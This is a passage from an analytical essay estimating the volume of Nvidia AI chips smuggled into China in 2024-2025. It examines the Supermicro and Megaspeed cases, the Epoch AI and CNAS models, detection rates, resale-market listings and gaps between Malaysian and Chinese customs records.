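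The number of chips is also an estimate, because prosecutors give the value of the servers and Epoch has to convert it. Epoch's figure of 80,000 chips implies an average of $31,250 per chip. That looks low, since a server with eight H100s has cost about $270,000, or $33,750 per chip, and half of the chips in Epoch's estimate are B200s, which are newer and more expensive. At $33,750 each, the same money would have bought about 74,000 chips. With that count and the factor of 2.3 for B200s in ordinary eight-chip servers, the estimate for this case would fall from 141,000 to about 122,000 H100e. This correction is smaller than the one for servers that never reached China.

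Prosecutors also allege that the defendants set up thousands of non-working dummy servers to pass inspections at sites where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases. If the real servers held eight chips each, 80,000 chips would have filled 10,000 servers, so thousands of dummies would be consistent with the alleged scale. The dummies suggest that the real servers had gone elsewhere, but they don't show where.

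Only one defendant, Sun, has admitted guilt. He pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Another count was obstruction of justice, according to Patel (2026), *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. His plea makes it much harder to doubt that servers were diverted, but it establishes only his own guilt, and no court has yet ruled on how many servers reached China.

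Liaw denied the charges on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Patel reported that the court had moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, so evidence about quantities may come out then. Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process.

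On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that adds a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao. They accuse him of coordinating shipments to China and using his companies to hide who the servers were for, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). He is also a fugitive. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that the alleged value is still a little over $2.5 billion, so the new charges are no reason to raise the Supermicro figure. But they connect the case to Megaspeed, the other large entry on the list.

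### Megaspeed: chips missing from an inventory

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. Epoch counts the difference, 50,000 chips, as alleged diversion.

Chips missing from an inventory may not have been smuggled, since they could have been in storage, in transit or at another company's data centre when Nvidia made its count. The gap could also understate the number of missing chips if Nvidia counted dummy equipment as real. The Supermicro case shows that this can happen, although nobody has alleged it about Nvidia's count at Megaspeed. Epoch assumes that between none and all of the 50,000 missing chips reached China, with a midpoint of 25,000 chips,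 or about 55,500 H100e.

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore's police found no offence, but they warned the chief executive and barred her from re-entering the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations continue.

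Reuters later obtained internal records of about $13.3 billion in Megaspeed deals from 2024 and 2025. That total includes deposits and loans as well as contracts (The Straits Times, *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals*, 2026), so it would be a mistake to convert it into a number of chips. At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, it would buy about 390,000 chips, nearly three times as many as the company is known to have imported.

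One of the larger records is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. At about $3.5 million each, the systems are probably racks of 72 chips, for a total of nearly 32,000. But the order amended an agreement to supply computing capacity from data centres abroad, and the customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026), a summary of the Reuters investigation, says the records do not prove that any hardware entered China. The records therefore support an innocent explanation for some of Megaspeed's purchases, namely that it may have been renting the chips out from Southeast Asia, which US rules generally permitted at the time.

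The US government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex in late November 2026 over concerns that advanced hardware could reach unauthorised users. Alibaba disputes the decision and says Apex never broke US export rules.

The December indictment is the first to allege that defendants diverted servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful. Nvidia's chief executive had told Congress the week before that he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips, though Nvidia has delayed a quarterly filing while it examines possible export violations, as The Straits Times reported.

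These charges make it more likely that some chips bought for Megaspeed reached China, but they provide little evidence about the missing 50,000. The servers in the indictment came from Supermicro, whereas the reporting that Epoch relied on named Nvidia and another server maker, Aivres, as Megaspeed's suppliers. Half still seems a reasonable assumption for the count.

### Whether the two cases overlap

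The new allegations suggest Epoch was right to treat Megaspeed and Company-1 as different companies. Supermicro says it blocked Megaspeed starting in February 2025, but Company-1 was still receiving Supermicro servers that spring. Sun also told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass compliance checks, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

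The same server could still appear in both figures if Megaspeed imported it and prosecutors included it in the $2.5 billion. Servers that went to China through other buyers would not be in Megaspeed's import records, and so not in the 50,000, which probably limits the overlap. In the worst case, the Supermicro figure already includes every Megaspeed chip that reached China, and an estimator should add nothing for Megaspeed.

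The list may also omit some chips. Prosecutors allege that Liaw asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers that were really for Megaspeed. At eight chips per server, that is at least 8,000 chips, or between 8,000 and 20,000 H100e depending on the model. The list should include these servers if they reached China by the end of 2025 and are not already counted in the $2.5 billion. However, the allegation as reported is that Liaw requested the order, not that the servers were delivered.

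### From 282,000 alleged to about 600,000 smuggled

A reader can approximate Epoch's simulation by putting middle values into the formula. Counting Supermicro at three quarters, Megaspeed at half and everything else in full gives:

(0.75 × 141,000) + (0.5 × 111,000) + 30,000 ≈ 191,000 H100e

Epoch's median estimate for reporting accuracy is 80%, with a 90% interval from 61% to 94%. This factor applies on top of the discounts for particular cases, so the calculation counts 60% of the Supermicro allegation and 40% of the missing Megaspeed chips. The total after these adjustments is about 153,000 H100e. Dividing that by a detection rate of 25% gives about 612,000, somewhat above Epoch's median of 530,000.

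The result depends on how the two large cases are treated, but much more on the detection rate. All figures below are in H100e and assume 80% reporting accuracy.

| Cases counted | 10% detected | 25% detected | 60% detected | 80% detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro at three quarters, Megaspeed at half | 1,530,000 | 612,000 | 255,000 | 191,000 |
| The same, with all of Megaspeed | 1,974,000 | 790,000 | 329,000 | 247,000 |
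| The same, with none of Megaspeed | 1,086,000 | 434,000 | 181,000 | 136,000 |
| Only the $510 million for Supermicro, Megaspeed at half | 914,000 | 366,000 | 152,000 | 114,000 |

At a 25% detection rate, leaving out Megaspeed lowers the total by 178,000 H100e. That is more than the computing power of all the missing chips combined, because each H100e left after the case discounts adds 3.2 H100e to the total (0.8 ÷ 0.25). An error about a large case is multiplied by the same factor.

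The last row is the most cautious reading of the Supermicro charges because it counts only the servers for which prosecutors give a specific value. The total is still 366,000 H100e at a 25% detection rate. At that rate, it would fall below 200,000 only if the estimate counted just the $510 million and also excluded Megaspeed.

### Which detection rate Epoch used

Epoch's main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, with a median of 25%, but a note gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The upper bound largely determines the low end of the estimated total.

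The figures in the note fit a lognormal distribution, which is often used for quantities that could be several times higher or lower than the best guess. Its median is the square root of the product of its lower and upper bounds. With bounds of 10% and 60%, the median is 24.5%, and raising the upper bound to 80% would make it about 28%.

Epoch's published results fit the wider range better. Dividing 153,000 by 28% gives about 540,000, close to the published median of 530,000. Including the uncertainty in the two large cases and in reporting accuracy gives a 90% interval of roughly 180,000 to 1.6 million, matching Epoch's. The narrower range would give a median of about 620,000 and a lower end of about 235,000. Epoch probably ran the simulation with 80% and left the note unchanged from an earlier version, although this is only a reconstruction by hand.

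### Testing the detection rate

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips, so Epoch draws on research on other crimes, citing rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these crimes closer to chip smuggling than drug trafficking is, because chip smugglers also have to deceive suppliers and falsify records. Epoch also argues that detecting shipments is easier than intercepting them, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can discover earlier shipments, while border officers have to stop each shipment as it passes.

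The comparison has a problem if the borrowed rates refer to the share of cases that investigators find, because the formula needs the share of computing power. The two can be very different when a few cases are enormous. Suppose the twelve listed cases are a quarter of all cases, leaving 36 hidden, and each hidden case is about as big as the average of the ten smaller listed ones, 3,000 H100e. The hidden cases would then add 108,000 H100e to the 153,000 already found, for a total of only about 261,000. Investigators would have detected 59% of the computing power.

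Large operations are probably easier to find because they involve more people and paperwork, and someone has to account for thousands of servers. This is a reason to assume a detection rate above 25%. But one more hidden operation as large as the alleged Supermicro scheme would greatly weaken this argument, and that scheme allegedly supplied huge numbers of servers before anyone was charged.

Delays lower the rate. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but the first charges to mention diversion on its behalf came in December 2026. In the Thai case, more than two years passed between the failed orders and the charges. Much of the smuggling of late 2025 could therefore have been under investigation or unknown when Epoch made its list in April 2026.

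Another way to test each detection rate is to work out how much undetected smuggling it implies. Company-1's purchases cost about $17,700 per H100e on Epoch's figures. At 25% detection, the undetected chips amount to 459,000 H100e and would have cost about $8 billion at that price. At 10% detection, they would have cost about $24 billion over two years, which is almost a quarter of Nvidia's compute revenue in the single fiscal year to January 2025. Smugglers would also have brought nearly 8% of the world's AI computing power into China. Smuggling on that scale is hard to believe without more signs of it, but it isn't impossible.

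The high end is hard to accept for the opposite reason. If investigators had found 80%, only about 38,000 H100e would remain hidden, much less than the discounted figure for Supermicro alone. Journalists and prosecutors would also have had to uncover that share within months of the end of 2025, despite the delays in known cases.

Epoch also estimates the total from the dealers' market in China, which provides a check that does not depend on tax evasion or fraud. The median of this estimate is about 700,000 H100e. If the median is right, the 153,000 found so far are 22% of the total, close to the share Epoch assumed. But the estimate's 90% interval is so wide that the share could be anywhere from 7% to 67%.

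A rate of around 25% to 30% therefore seems a fair central guess, and 50% is easier to defend than 10%. At 50%, the middle values for the cases give 306,000 H100e.

### Cases that came to light after April 2026

In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan brought charges over 130 servers with B300 chips, the successors to the B200. At eight chips each, the servers would hold 1,040 chips. At 2.3 to 2.5 H100e per chip, that is about 2,400 to 2,600 H100e, or less than 1% of Epoch's list. Nvidia began shipping the B300 only in 2025, so the servers could have moved before or after the count's cut-off at the end of that year, and the date of the charges doesn't settle which. An estimator should leave them out until there is evidence of when they arrived in China.

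The 72 servers that Malaysian customs officers stopped in June 2026 are not included in the count, because they never reached China and the attempt came after the period ended.

Shao's case concerns events in 2024 and 2025, within the period, but the Supermicro figure probably already includes most of the servers. The main possible addition is the order through the Japanese company.

When a new case does belong to the period, adding it to the list should also raise the detection rate, because its chips move from the undetected part of the total to the detected part. With 153,000 H100e found out of 612,000, a previously undetected case of 10,000 H100e would raise the rate from 25% to about 27% and leave the total unchanged. Dividing by the old rate would wrongly raise the estimate by 32,000 H100e at the middle values.

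A discovery should raise the total only if it is larger or comes sooner than the estimator expected. The Taiwanese servers are far too few to raise it. Proof that all 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips reached China would raise it, because Epoch had already listed those chips but counted them at only half their number.

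## Counting smuggled chips from the resale market in China

The second way to estimate smuggling starts with the dealers who openly sell restricted chips in China, and it needs no detection rate:

chips smuggled in a year = number of sellers × chips each sells in a year ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through such sellers

Multiplying the result by the H100e per chip gives the computing power. Because the chips on sale are already in China, the estimator doesn't have to judge whether a diverted server got there. The method is difficult because dealers advertise their goods but rarely disclose how much they sell in a year.

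Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist built a model of this kind for CNAS to estimate smuggling in 2024. Epoch AI later extended the model to 2025, and ChinaTalk used the CNAS result as its 2024 figure, so the Epoch AI and ChinaTalk estimates of the smuggled total both rest partly on the same model.

### What sellers offered in 2024

By mid-2024 more than 70 distributors were advertising Nvidia's restricted chips online, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Underground Network* (2024). Its reporters reached 25 of them, and many said they could supply dozens of high-end chips a month. A month later, Swanson and Fu's *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, in The New York Times, described larger deals in Shenzhen. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and a business owner showed the reporters a message arranging delivery of more than 2,000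 chips for $103 million. According to Epoch AI, the Times investigation also found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips. The two newspapers probably found many of the same sellers, so adding their counts together would overstate the total.

CNAS searched for H100s and H200s on the forum Baidu Tieba and the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao, then checked each result by hand. It found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards, 132 in all. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba also gave their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards. Applying these averages to every listing gives:

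(57 × 1,200) + (75 × 400) = 98,400 chips

CNAS presumably arrived at its implied stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024 this way. CNAS calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable" and uses the listings mainly as evidence that the market exists.

### The CNAS model for 2024

CNAS starts with 70 sellers and assumes the true number could be about half or double that, with a 90% interval of 38 to 150. It assumes the average seller sells between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The low end matches the average in press reports, about 200 chips a year. The high end allows for reports of typical monthly orders in the hundreds and of single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips.

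If the number of sellers and the number of chips each sells per year both follow lognormal distributions, their medians are about 75 and 1,565, which multiply to about 117,000 chips a year. Other combinations of values give very different totals.

| Sellers | 204 chips each | 1,565 chips each | 12,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 7,800 | 59,000 | 456,000 |
| 75 | 15,300 | 117,000 | 900,000 |
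| 150 | 30,600 | 235,000 | 1,800,000 |

CNAS also models a second route, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips in bulk and divert some of them to China. It assumes one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. The middle values give about 63,000 diverted chips. CNAS assigns a 75% chance that smugglers used only dealers in 2024, a 20% chance that they used both routes, and a 5% chance that the whole framework is wrong.

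The published median is about 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk reports a 90% interval of roughly 17,500 to 780,000, while CNAS gives the range more loosely as 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch later estimated that 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers. Dividing 117,000 by 82% is a simpler calculation and gives nearly the same result, 143,000. Both adjustments allow for chips that bypass ordinary dealers, but the close match is a coincidence.

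The weakest input is the number of chips per seller. Its middle value, 1,565 a year, is about 130 a month, nearly eight times the press average. If 75 sellers each sold two dozen to five dozen chips a month, as the Journal's interviews suggest, they would sell only 22,000 to 54,000 a year in total. The rest of the estimate depends on large sellers, whom reporters met only a few times.

CNAS argues, plausibly, that the press may have missed bigger and more professional operations. But it also expects that its numbers don't fully reflect how hard smuggling is, because it focused on how a scheme could succeed. Its 2023 forecast was much lower, with a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

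Converting the chips into computing power adds another uncertainty. ChinaTalk counts the 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e because it expects that smugglers mainly chose H100s and H200s. Epoch AI interprets the CNAS model as assuming that about a third of the chips were A100s, in which case the same number of chips would equal about 103,000 H100e. With that mix, ChinaTalk's total for the two years would fall by about 8%.

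### How a few large sellers widen the range

The range of 204 to 12,000 chips could describe uncertainty about the average number per seller or variation between sellers. The result depends heavily on which interpretation is used.

CNAS treats the uncertainty about sales per seller as uncertainty about the average. Each run of its simulation picks one sales figure and applies it to every seller, so an unusually high figure raises sales for all of them at once. With 75 sellers, the total can range from 15,000 to 900,000 chips.

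If the range describes individual sellers instead, a few large ones coexist with many small ones. Epoch AI reads it as a 95% interval, and on that reading the average is well above the middle value:

average = 1,565 × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(12,000 ÷ 204) ÷ 3.92 ≈ 1.04

The average is about 2,690 chips per seller, so 75 sellers would sell about 202,000 a year. The largest tenth, seven or eight firms, would account for about 40% of sales. But drawing a separate figure for each seller also makes the total look too certain, because high and low draws largely cancel out. The 90% interval would be only about 150,000 to 260,000.

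Epoch considers the first approach's range unrealistically wide and the second's unrealistically narrow. Its own version assumes that sellers differ but also share good and bad years. This seems right, since a crackdown in Malaysia or a new Nvidia model would affect most of them at once.

It also means that counting more small shops would hardly improve the estimate. Finding out whether the market has three or ten sellers that each sell 12,000 chips a year would help much more, because the difference is 84,000 chips, more than half the CNAS median.

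### Epoch's extension to 2025

Reporters published fewer seller counts in 2025, so Epoch widened its 90% interval to 20 to 200 sellers. The middle value falls from 75 to 63, though Epoch doesn't claim the market shrank. The products changed, and by March 2025 Chinese traders were selling systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some promising delivery within six weeks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by WorldECR (2025).

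Epoch AI divides 2025 into the months before, during and after the H20 ban, which lasted from April to July. For the months outside the ban, it uses the same sales range as for 2024. For the months of the ban, it raises the top of the range to a rate of 40,000 chips a year, which it expects only 1% of sellers to exceed.

The higher ceiling allows for one company, Gate of the Era, which sold almost $400 million of chips in those three months. Wu and Olcott (2025), in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, reported those sales as part of a total of at least $1 billion, which Epoch converts into about 24,000 chips. At the same rate, Gate of the Era's sales come to about 9,600 chips a quarter, or 38,000 a year.

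Epoch then divides the sales by the share that goes through dealers. Its median estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The calculation below comes fairly close to that median. It uses the average seller instead of the middle one and takes the H100e per chip from Epoch's combined yearly totals.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 75 | 63 |
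| Average chips per seller | 2,690 | 3,240 |
| Chips sold by dealers | 202,000 | 204,000 |
| All smuggled chips, at 82% through dealers | 246,000 | 249,000 |
| H100e per chip | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| H100e | 231,000 | 426,000 |

The total is 657,000 H100e. The 2025 average assumes that sellers moved about 4,900 chips a year during the ban and 2,690 a year otherwise. In this reconstruction, the number of chips hardly changes between the two years, and nearly all the growth in computing power comes from better chips. The 2025 figure therefore depends heavily on how many of the smuggled chips were B200s, which cannot be determined from seller counts.

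The total also depends on how many chips dealers sold after July. Epoch says it is unclear whether the grey market recovered when legal H20 sales failed to resume. If dealers kept selling at the higher rate until December, the total would be roughly 130,000 H100e higher.

### Fake and repeated listings

Posting a listing costs almost nothing, and the Wall Street Journal warned that dealers could be advertising chips they didn't have, or refurbished older ones, though it thought convincing counterfeits were nearly impossible to make. Counting only the 25 sellers its reporters reached would give 39,000 chips at the CNAS middle value, which is too low because dealers they couldn't reach may still be real. The low end of 38 sellers already allows for nearly half of the 70 to be fake or duplicates.

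Reporting from 2025 confirms that real dealers were easy to find. For *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), the American computer-hardware outlet Gamers Nexus interviewed middlemen, repairers and users in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan. Its editor, Steve Burke, said in ChinaTalk's *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China* that he began by searching Alibaba for banned chips by name and messaging the sellers. One of the two main middlemen he found ran a trading company alone and didn't know which cards US rules banned.

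Such a dealer may be genuine and still sell very few AI accelerators. He and Burke discussed the RTX 5090, a gaming card that US rules also restrict, and a seller who deals mostly in gaming cards should not count as selling 1,565 data-centre chips a year. Gamers Nexus values the black market at billions of dollars a year, which is too vague to test the model because, at the $32,400 that dealers typically asked for an H100 in 2024, 117,000 chips would cost $3.8 billion and half as many nearly $2 billion.

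Repeated listings affect the stock figure more than they affect the seller count. CNAS says it found about as many sellers as the Journal did, so the 132 listings probably came from around 70 sellers. If each seller listed its entire stock each time, the implied stock would be about 52,000 chips instead of 98,400.

### Stock and yearly sales

The 100,000 H100s were chips that dealers said they had in stock at one time, whereas the model estimates what they sold in a year, so the similarity of the two numbers doesn't confirm either one. If dealers did have 100,000 chips and replaced them every three months, they would sell 400,000 a year. With 25,000 in stock, they would sell 100,000 a year at the same pace.

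Much of the advertised stock may have been chips that dealers could order rather than chips they held. Some merchants told The Wall Street Journal that they had up to dozens of chips in stock and could deliver larger preorders in one to two weeks. Advertised stocks on Baidu Tieba averaged 400 and 1,200 chips. If several dealers shared a supplier, they could have advertised the same chips, and adding up their stocks would count those chips more than once.

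For this reason CNAS was right to leave the stock figure out of its multiplication. A better test would be to follow particular dealers for several months and record their deliveries. The Journal came closest to this when it saw customs filings for a Shenzhen merchant who received 60 Nvidia chips in two shipments in March 2024. The filings did not specify the type of chip, but the merchant said they were A100s. If he received 60 every month, he would sell about 720 a year, which is more than the press average but less than half the middle value in the model.

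### Chips sold more than once

Smuggled chips often change hands several times inside China. Burke described smugglers supplying middlemen, who sell to users, sometimes after another firm has modified the card. Gate of the Era also sold partly through secondary distributors, according to Wu and Olcott. If a researcher counts sales by both a wholesaler and the dealer it supplies, the same chip is counted twice. If half of all chips passed through two counted sellers and the rest through one, 117,000 sales would represent only 78,000 chips. Neither CNAS nor Epoch explicitly deducts for this double counting.

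Second-hand chips can also inflate the total. Chinese companies legally bought nearly 200,000 A100s before the first controls, and reselling them isn't smuggling. CNAS avoids this problem in its listings search by looking only for H100s and H200s, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China at the time. The Journal's sellers also offered A100s. The problem will get worse in any count for 2026, which could include licensed H200s.

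Repair adds to the second-hand trade. Independent shops told Gamers Nexus that they salvage processors from dead circuit boards and fit them with more memory. A chip smuggled in 2024 could therefore be repaired or improved, sold again in 2025, and counted in both years' sales. This also suggests that smuggled chips may last longer than expected without Nvidia's support. Burke told ChinaTalk that the part that fails is usually a cheap component, not the processor. But he was describing video cards, and a large cluster is much harder to maintain.

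### Purchases that reporters cannot see

Some buyers arrange smuggling themselves, without a dealer. Epoch AI estimates that dealers handle 82% of smuggled chips, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%. Its reasons are that the open market is large and every known diversion case involved middlemen. But middlemen make a case easier to discover, so the known cases probably understate the private trade. If dealers handle only 57%, the simple 2024 estimate rises from 143,000 chips to 206,000. If they handle 96%, it falls to 122,000.

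CNAS gives another reason to expect more private trade among large buyers, who can get lower prices and more reliable deliveries by negotiating with suppliers higher up the chain. Burke saw a possible example, of a kind that would never appear on Taobao, at a company in Taiwan that tests hardware for other firms. Staff there told him that the Grace Blackwell systems in the room were going to China, but did not let him film them.

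C4ADS (2024) used buyers' records instead, identifying 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips from more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents. In a later search, covering July 2025 to January 2026, C4ADS found at least 56 restricted chips and said that its findings understated the volume. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that universities often hide the chips in large mixed orders and buy through regional resellers not licensed to sell Nvidia products. This supports Epoch's view that dealers matter, at least for universities.

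Company disclosures can involve far more chips. *China AI Firm Discloses $92 Million of Banned Nvidia Chip Servers* (Lin and Hawkins, 2026) describes a single firm's servers. At $34,000 to $51,500 per chip, they would hold roughly 1,800 to 2,700 chips, more than the model's middle seller handles in a year. If the firm bought through a dealer, the purchase is evidence for the large sellers that the model requires. If it bought directly, the purchase belongs to the 18% of the trade that Epoch adds without observing it.

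## Checking the counts against customs records

Both ways of estimating the smuggled total depend on what prosecutors, reporters and dealers reveal. Customs records provide a separate check. When a server travels from Malaysia to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs should record an import. Economists call the two countries' records of the same trade mirror data. The records rarely match exactly, but a very large difference suggests someone may have hidden or mislabelled goods on one side.

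When AI chips are smuggled, the export record is more likely to be missing than the import record. A trader who sends restricted servers from Malaysia to China breaks US law and, since July 2025, has also needed a Malaysian permit. The importer has less to fear, because dealers can legally sell the chips inside China. Hiding the servers could even add to the importer's risk, because China charges 13% value-added tax on most imports and declaring nothing would evade it. However, the tax also gives importers a reason to declare a low price, which would make the trade look smaller than it is.

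### The Malaysian gap

In September 2026, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is $3.2 billion, or 84% of what China recorded. Juniewicz describes the pattern as consistent with smuggling, but doesn't claim that the records prove it.

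Malaysia had enough hardware to divert. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems there in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. In April, Malaysia imported $2.74 billion of graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, according to Taiwanese data cited in Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. The shipments in those two months alone exceed the two-year gap.

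However, the surge in imports is weak evidence of smuggling. Microsoft and Alibaba were opening data centres in Malaysia in 2025, according to TrendForce (2025), and buyers were hurrying to get hardware before a planned US rule on chip exports took effect.

Malaysia introduced its permits under US pressure (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). The two-year totals combine the months before and after that change, so they cannot show whether the gap shrank. Monthly figures could, but an analyst would need to examine each country's records separately. A fall in China's recorded imports would suggest that the trade had stopped or moved to another route. If Malaysia's recorded exports rose instead, more traders were probably declaring what they shipped. The permits could also have widened the gap by giving smugglers another reason to hide their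 shipments.

Malaysia's records may be poor for other reasons. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the country's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips because his officials lacked proper records of the customers. If the authorities don't know who has the chips, they will struggle to notice when some leave the country.

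### Converting the gap into chips

Customs figures give the value of whole servers, so the price per chip has to include a share of the rest of the machine:

chips = value of the gap ÷ (price of a server ÷ AI chips per server)

The table applies several prices to the full $3.2 billion. The first three rows use prices and chip models from Epoch AI's list of cases. The last row uses an order that Liu describes in *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*. A Chinese electrical appliance company agreed to buy 300 servers with eight H100s each for $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia.

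| Source of the price | Price per chip | Assumed models | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fraud cases in Singapore | $25,000 | H100 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| Supermicro indictment | $31,250 | Half B200 | 102,000 | 180,000 |
| Black-market sales, April to July 2025 | $41,700 | 55% B200 | 77,000 | 141,000 |
| Order through the Malaysian broker | $50,000 | H100 | 64,000 | 64,000 |

The estimated computing power varies almost threefold, and the choice of chip model affects it about as much as the price does. The Supermicro row has fewer chips than the Singapore row but 40% more computing power, because half of the Supermicro chips are B200s. Using the price and models that Epoch assumes for Megaspeed's missing chips would raise the total further, to about 209,000 H100e.

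Most of these prices are estimates. Both Singapore cases come to exactly $25,000 per chip, which suggests that Epoch assumed that price and used it to calculate the number of chips. The broker's price is more reliable because Liu gives both the value and the number of servers. It comes to $400,000 per server, about the same as in a Malaysian seizure in October 2026, although servers seized that June were worth only about $180,000 each.

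The chip count depends on the price importers declared to customs, which should normally be the price they actually paid. Epoch says resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. The first two rows use manufacturers' prices, so they probably give too many chips unless importers understated what they paid. The black-market row seems the best guide, since it uses resale prices and a mix of models from the same period. It gives about 141,000 H100e if the whole gap consists of smuggled AI servers. Each $1 billion of the gap that is something else would lower this by 44,000.

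That is about a fifth of Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 H100e for all smuggling, so the two figures agree only if the gap leaves out about four-fifths of the trade. It certainly leaves out some, since servers could have gone through Thailand or Vietnam or entered China undeclared, and smugglers can also carry chips across the border without a server. But a fifth seems low for such a common route, which is a weak reason to prefer a total below Epoch's median. If the gap accounted for a third of the trade, for example, the total would be about 423,000 H100e, close to ChinaTalk's estimate.

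The gap and the known cases may include many of the same servers, so adding them together could count those servers twice. Under Epoch's middle assumptions, about $1.9 billion of the Supermicro servers and $850 million of Megaspeed's missing hardware reached China. The total, roughly $2.7 billion, is not far below the gap.

### Innocent explanations for the gap

Freight costs are the easiest explanation to rule out. Countries usually include shipping and insurance in the value of imports but not of exports. Even if these added 10%, a lot for goods as expensive as servers, they would raise Malaysia's $0.6 billion only to $0.66 billion. Servers that left Malaysia in one year and arrived in the next can't explain much either, because the comparison covers two years and the trip takes days or weeks.

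Ordinary servers could explain some of China's imports from Malaysia, but they don't easily explain the $3.2 billion gap between the two countries' records. Malaysia does have a server industry. TrendForce reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in the state of Johor since 2023, and that Supermicro's new capacity there, which began shipping in late 2024, can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Some of that output may well go to China. But a company selling ordinary servers has no reason to hide the export, so both countries should record it. Ordinary servers could therefore account for the gap only if there were also some other problem with the records.

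Product codes could be the problem, because Malaysia could record a machine as a part while China records the same machine as a server. Countries share only the first six digits of the codes they use for traded goods, and those digits don't distinguish AI servers from other computers. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* warns that the codes it uses for AI hardware capture all chips, computers and parts. More detailed national codes help only a little. Waugh's *Trade in AI-Related Products* (2026) used a language model to work out which ten-digit US codes cover products used in AI infrastructure.

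An analyst can test whether different labels explain the gap by adding computer parts and electrical components to the comparison. If Malaysia recorded about $3 billion more of these exports to China than China recorded as imports, different labels would explain most of the gap. The mislabeling could still be deliberate. Fortune reports that the servers Malaysia stopped in October 2026 were falsely declared as electrical components.

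Transit is harder to rule out as the reason Malaysia has no record of an export. A country may leave goods out of its export figures if they pass through a free trade zone without formally entering its territory, so the record could be missing even if no one lied to Malaysia's statisticians. Malaysian officers made both of the 2026 seizures in such a zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* and The Next Web. Knowing that servers were in transit would not establish what was inside them.

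The difference between country of origin and country of dispatch could matter even more. UN guidelines recommend that countries record imports by where the goods were made and exports by their last known destination. Suppose a factory in Johor sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, who resells it to a company in Shenzhen. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, while China records an import of Malaysian origin. The two countries' records won't match, even if everyone fills in the forms correctly and the server contains no restricted chips. Hong Kong's records of goods it re-exports to the mainland, broken down by origin, would show how often this happens.

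The same rule can hide smuggling from the comparison. If smugglers store a server made in Taiwan in Malaysia, then send it to China with its true origin on the papers, China should record it as Taiwanese, so it would add nothing to the Malaysian gap.

Legal H20s are another possible explanation. Until April 2025, a factory in Malaysia could lawfully put H20s in servers for Chinese customers, and some of those servers could have travelled through Hong Kong. China spent about $18 billion on H20s, so less than a fifth of them would be enough to fill the gap. Treating these servers as smuggled would count their chips twice, because the legal total already includes them.

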